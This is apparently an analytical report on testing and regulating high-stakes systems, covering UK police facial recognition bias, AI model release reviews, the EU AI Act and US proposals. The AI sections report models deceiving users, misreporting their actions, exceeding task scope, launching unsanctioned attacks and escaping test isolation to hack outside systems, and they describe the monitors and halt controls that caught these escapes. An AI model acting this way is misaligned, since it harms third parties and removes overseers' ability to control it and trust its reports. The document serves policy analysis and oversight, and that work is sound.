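|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with a Black woman's photograph gave a false match 9.9 percent of the time, almost 100 times as often as searches with a white woman's. White women would have the same rate only at a threshold between 0.70 and 0.75, so 0.80 is in effect a looser setting for Black women. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed 13 percent of Black people who were in the database, compared with 2 percent of Asian people.

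A false match in a stored-image search mostly harms the person in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 percent of the false top matches, although they account for 1 percent of arrests among the six groups. Asian men would make up 27 percent of false top matches and account for 7 percent of arrests, while white men would make up 29 percent and account for 69 percent. The gaps may be smaller in practice, because the test database held as many Black women as white men and the real one almost certainly does not.

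Other features of the test probably make the software seem more accurate than it is in use. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV images. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test's, so it contains more strangers who resemble any given suspect. If every added photograph carried the same independent risk of a false match, a false-match rate of 0.2 percent would rise to about 19 percent. The actual increase is probably smaller, since some faces produce many false matches and others hardly any, but police cannot assume that the test's figures apply in use.

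The perfect result at 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people, and several pictures of one face tend to give the same result. If the searches were independent, the zero-failure bound would rule out a failure rate above 0.08 percent. Counting each person only once raises the bound to 0.7 percent for the whole group and about 5 percent for the 60 Black women.

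### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the database software in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

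Those percentages do not show whether the complaint was justified. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people the police search for are in the database, and that a low threshold correctly matches all 15 but also gives false matches for 41 of the other 85, producing 56 leads. At the laboratory's error rates, a threshold of 0.90 would leave about 14 correct leads and no false ones. The forces would therefore have lost 41 useless leads and about one good one.

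But a blurred image of the right person gets a lower score than a sharp one. If most of the 56 leads were correct, the higher threshold made the police miss dozens of genuine suspects in every 100 searches. The council could have checked a few hundred of the lost leads to see how many had turned out to be the right person. The laboratory's report does not give the threshold the police use, so outsiders cannot use the test results to work out how many suspects were missed either.

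There is a reasonable argument for a low threshold. With no threshold at all, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A trained examiner who treats the results as people to rule out may solve more crimes with a long list than an empty one, provided the examiner rejects the wrong faces.

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The ICO, the data regulator, had found out about the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The customers had therefore weighed false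 matches against lost leads by themselves, and the ICO had no chance to object because it did not know about the decision.

Newer software might have reduced both kinds of error. The database was still running a version Cognitec released in 2020, although the company had updated the software several times since (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another vendor, Idemia, for a new national matching service.

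### Arrests and human checks

Supporters of facial recognition point to the arrests it has helped police make. The Metropolitan Police recorded 962 of these arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, for offences including rape, according to *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025). Fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to another 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before.

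The arrests are a benefit, though police would have found some of these people anyway. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no comparison with a similar area without cameras. Arrest totals also leave out the people officers stopped by mistake, and judging the threshold requires counting them.

The police's other argument is that software never makes the decision. Officials told the Morning Star that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match from the national database. If each wrongly accepted 5 percent of false matches, and their errors were independent, only 25 of every 10,000 false matches would get past both. But their errors may not be independent, because both look at the same two faces, which the software paired because they look alike, and the investigator may know that a colleague has already accepted the match.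 If the second check caught none of the first person's mistakes, 500 of the 10,000 would get through.

Critics call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion more than it deserves. After bias in the facial recognition system itself became public, the government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether it had affected anyone. The inspectorate's November 2026 report, described in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), found signs of automation bias. Some investigators did not know a match was intelligence and not evidence, some acted without enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

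The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Human checks reduce the number of wrongful arrests, but they do not make the risk equal across groups. If officers catch 95 percent of false matches in every group, a group with 100 times as many false matches as another still has 100 times as many that officers miss.

The same inspectorate had earlier, in 2025, urged forces to "fully exploit" stored-image searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police had already run more than 250,000 searches in 2024. The two recommendations can both be right, since the searches solve crimes, but at that volume even a small failure rate in the checks could affect many people.

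Lower error rates would not satisfy every critic. Big Brother Watch calls live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance", an objection that would still apply if the software never made a mistake.

### The planned law

Britain still has no law specific to police facial recognition. The government promised one on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that opened in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would give authorised bodies specific powers and obligations and create an independent oversight body to enforce standards.

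Police could use live cameras only where they believe wanted people might be present, which should reduce the share of false alerts. The technology would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. For now, the ICO can audit forces under data protection law. It made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of the recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

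The police lowered the threshold in 2024 after an independent test had already found the bias, so a duty to test would not by itself have prevented the reversal. A stronger rule would make forces publish the threshold with its error rates for each group, and require the oversight body's consent before anyone lowered it. In its announcement, the Home Office did not set a maximum error rate or say who would set the threshold.

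The replacement algorithm, which the Home Office calls "highly accurate and without bias", should be available to forces from 2027. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same set of volunteers as the Cognitec software, so the test can reveal large differences between groups but could easily miss small ones. Forces will also need to measure its errors on their own CCTV images and the full database.

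William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the oversight body would have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. In *New inquiry* (2026), the committee notes that earlier attempts to modernise the Police National Database failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

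## Releases of general-purpose models and the EU AI Act

Police forces know what facial recognition software is for, so they can test it for that purpose. But developers release general-purpose AI models, such as GPT or Claude, before customers have found most of their uses. Suppose a software firm uses one of these models to build a tool that ranks emergency calls for a fire service. The developer has tested the model on mathematics and programming, but not on calls from frightened people describing smoke. The firm trusts the well-known model to interpret speech, the fire service trusts the firm, and the dispatcher trusts the fire service.

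The firm might test the tool on 600 recorded calls about serious fires and find that it ranks every one as urgent. By the zero-failure bound, this rules out only miss rates above 0.5 percent. If the service gets 2,000 such calls a year, the tool could still miss up to ten. The developer may then replace the model with a newer version, to which the test results would not strictly apply.

### What usage policies ask of customers

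Developers deal with part of this problem through usage policies, which are terms that restrict what customers may do with a model.

| Developer and date of policy | Condition for high-stakes uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A person must review automated decisions in areas such as medicine, credit, policing and essential government services |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | In areas such as law, health care and insurance, a qualified professional must review the output, and the customer must disclose that it used AI |
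| Google, December 2024 | A person must supervise automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment and health care |
| Meta, for its Llama 3 models | No use in critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery |

Anthropic's conditions apply only to products that consumers use directly, so they would not cover a tool for dispatchers. Meta's ban is the strictest, but people run Llama on their own computers, where Meta cannot see how they use it.

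None of these conditions sets a failure rate or requires a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on a human reviewer. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten cuts the system's errors by 90%, but a dispatcher with a few seconds per call may catch far fewer, and the policies don't require anyone to measure the share caught. The developer would struggle to enforce human review, because it can see the requests that reach its model but not whether a person reads the answers. In practice, these terms mostly determine who is to blame after a failure. They are much weaker than Anthropic's outright bans on two military uses, which the Pentagon wanted to replace with "any lawful use".

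### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer has more control before release, when it can still withhold the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

*GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on keeping to the scope of its task, acting only with authorisation, and reporting accurately what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its task. These faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a colleague's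 files. The user can restore them from a backup if the agent reports the deletion, but if it claims to have removed only temporary files, nobody may notice until the backup is gone. A benchmark that measured only free disk space would count both cases as successes.

OpenAI alone decided to cancel the model's rollout. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outsiders had little information with which to check the decision. Several academics welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but Fazl Barez of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's said the published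 information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Baronchelli also compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said no carmaker should sell such a car. But all brakes sometimes fail, and carmakers can sell cars because there are standards for how well brakes must work. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra that month. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter without scores for both models on the same tests.

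Cancelling was bad for OpenAI's business. The company held its annual developer conference the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call the decision a stunt to excite investors, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI's willingness to harm its own business makes its concern more credible. However, its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and another incident would have hurt the company badly. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if other people bore nearly all of the harm from an incident.

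Jackson concluded that OpenAI had made the right decision but that no private company should make such a decision. A reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. These views are compatible because a regulator could have the power to forbid a release but not to force one.

OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem. The most useful evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would therefore have been its results on tests that OpenAI had not used while working on the failings.

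### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how a model moves from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) covers it in detail. OpenAI divides the process into three stages and reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, it can stop training or withhold the model.

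| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Anyone's work, including that of people who want to do harm | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

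During research, OpenAI does not rely on a model to behave well, because the model has not finished its safety training. Before employees can use it for real work, it must pass what OpenAI calls a "blocking" evaluation of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Like the early stage of a robotaxi service, internal use can then reveal faults that no test was designed to find. But OpenAI's employees are skilled and mostly well-intentioned, so months of internal use reveal little about how the model will respond to fraudsters or to callers reporting a fire.

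OpenAI tightened these rules after its own failures. In July, models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet. Both barriers had the same weak point, an internal service for software packages, which the agents used to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

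OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under stricter requirements. On 20 September, another agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

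A new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped little in September, when people took hours to give the order. A more useful change is that a job now stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those in other industries, for every large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case for a release is probably harder still, because a general-purpose model has no defined list of operating conditions, whereas Waymo can argue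 that its cars are safe on mapped streets in certain cities.

Companies therefore tend to base their policies on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before it is released, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it to selected organisations first and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

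A capability threshold determines when a company must add safeguards, but not how reliable those safeguards must be. If people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model and the safeguards block 99.9 percent of them, ten succeed. OpenAI's framework would require somebody to decide whether those safeguards are sufficient, but it sets no limit on the number of successful attempts.

The same gap appears in proposals for the whole industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development and a commitment not to underestimate a model's abilities in tests. OpenAI has proposed common safety checks that every developer would have to pass before building more capable AI, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build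 more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass.

### What outside testers can see

Anthropic publishes more figures about its models than OpenAI did about GPT-6.1 Astra. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in an isolated environment that had been deliberately weakened. The model used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

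The improvement since Mythos 5 is too large to be chance unless the test was very small. In 1,000 scenarios, the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent would be two cases, too few to rule out chance. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and a model may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test, so the figures don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Anthropic itself decides what counts as low risk.

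In August OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were good enough to continue, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Both companies were preparing for expected share offerings. Because their models and safeguards differed, both could have been right, but an outsider would have needed to see both companies' evidence to judge.

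In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will send staff: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is much narrower than an employee's, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

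OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It has a fair reason for some limits, because assessors with full access could leak what they read. But restricting whom they can talk to is a serious weakness. Under delegated certification at Boeing, employees who represented the regulator knew that a pilot had reacted slowly in a simulator, but the regulator did not. Assessors who see only what the company shows them could miss a similar warning.

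The programme should still improve on METR's September assessment of a Claude model, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Outside assessors can also influence the debate without a vote on releases. NPR reports that a METR assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

### The EU AI Act's duty of accuracy

The European Union regulates high-stakes uses directly. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems and excludes military systems. For the firm with the fire service tool, the process would have five steps.

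1. The firm classifies its tool. AI is high-risk if it is part of the safety of certain products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, or if it has a purpose on the Act's list. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and the dispatch of emergency services, so the tool is high-risk.
2. The firm decides how accurate the tool must be. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but gives no number.
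3. The firm states the tool's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
4. The firm checks that the tool complies. Vendors assess themselves for most purposes on the list. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, as do products that already needed one under other laws.
5. After the sale, the firm monitors the tool and reports serious incidents. The fire service must assign a competent person to oversee it.

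The third step gives the buyer something to compare, but how useful the comparison is depends heavily on the measure. If 2,000 of 50,000 calls a year concern serious fires, a tool that ranked every call as not urgent would be 96 percent accurate. The fire service needs to know what share of the serious calls the tool misses, but the Act leaves the vendor considerable freedom in choosing what to report.

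Technical standards are meant to explain what "appropriate" requires. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Authorities will presume that a vendor who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the law. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft released for public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management but not accuracy. The finished standards will probably explain how to choose and measure a level of accuracy without setting one, because no single number would suit both a fire service and a company that screens job applications.

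The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported. The delay spares vendors from guessing what the standards will require. It also gives them a reason to sell early, since the duties generally apply to a system sold before the start date only if its design later changes significantly.

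Self-assessment has the same practical advantages as delegation in aviation, and outside assessors could not quickly examine every hiring tool in Europe. Authorities can also demand a vendor's documentation later and impose a fine. But when the vendor chooses the measure, the threshold and the test, and then judges the result, an optimistic vendor can follow the process honestly and still approve a tool that misses too many fires. The EU could remedy this with little extra work by requiring outside assessors to approve the measure and the threshold for uses where a mistake could kill someone, and letting the vendor do the rest. The Federal Aviation Administration's failure to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots suggests that these two decisions should not be left to the vendor.

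### The Commission and the model underneath

Under the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it as if it had built the system. The original vendor must normally help by providing information and technical access, but Article 25 exempts vendors that have clearly forbidden high-risk uses. A company that ignores such a ban may therefore have less information about the system it relies on. A separate rule requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for the companies that build on them.

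Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets these duties and a similar law in California. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. A voluntary EU code of practice sets out the EU duties in more detail, including technical documentation for EU officials to review, according to a CIO Dive brief on the framework.

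The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission has the least power during testing, when the escape from OpenAI's isolated environment happened.

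The Commission can thus examine whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but misinterpreting one fire call in 200 is not a systemic risk in this sense. That failure falls under Article 15, and the firm assesses its own compliance with that article.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Commission's powers. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

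A 90-day wait would reveal more if a company could check results automatically than if people had to check them. If the company ran 10,000 realistic tasks a day and could automatically recognise every serious failure, finding none in 90 days would rule out failure rates above one in 300,000. If people had to check each result and managed 100 a day, it would rule out only rates above one in 3,000. The law would have to specify what happens during the wait, or a company could let the time pass without testing.

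Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's call for regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his earlier call for a slower pace. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had already argued in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic".

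The charge has some force, since a large company can afford rules that would ruin a small one. If outside testing costs $20 million, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion project and 40 percent to that of a $50 million one. Congress could avoid most of this disparity by exempting small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would set duties according to a developer's size and require independent audits and incident reports. The bill's first sponsors in July included two Republicans and a Democrat.

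The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If each company must wait when its model reaches a certain level, the leading company waits first and its rivals catch up. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, so it has less reason to want such a rule than a company that thinks it is behind.

A stronger form of the objection is about who writes the tests. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Barez similarly warned against letting companies capture the rules on outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. These institutions would help only if they could hire enough people to evaluate models without using the companies' own tests.

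If the government had the power to block training, a future administration could block a company's model because it disliked the company. The Trump administration excluded Anthropic from federal work after a dispute over contract terms. The government could also block a useful model out of excessive caution. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a short deadline and an appeal to a court.

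The main worry in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The EU's experience supports this, since the AI Act's accuracy requirement will start more than three years after the law passed. A law that listed particular tests would probably be out of date before it took effect. A law that set up a testing body and let it revise the tests would last longer, but legislators would be approving thresholds they had not seen.
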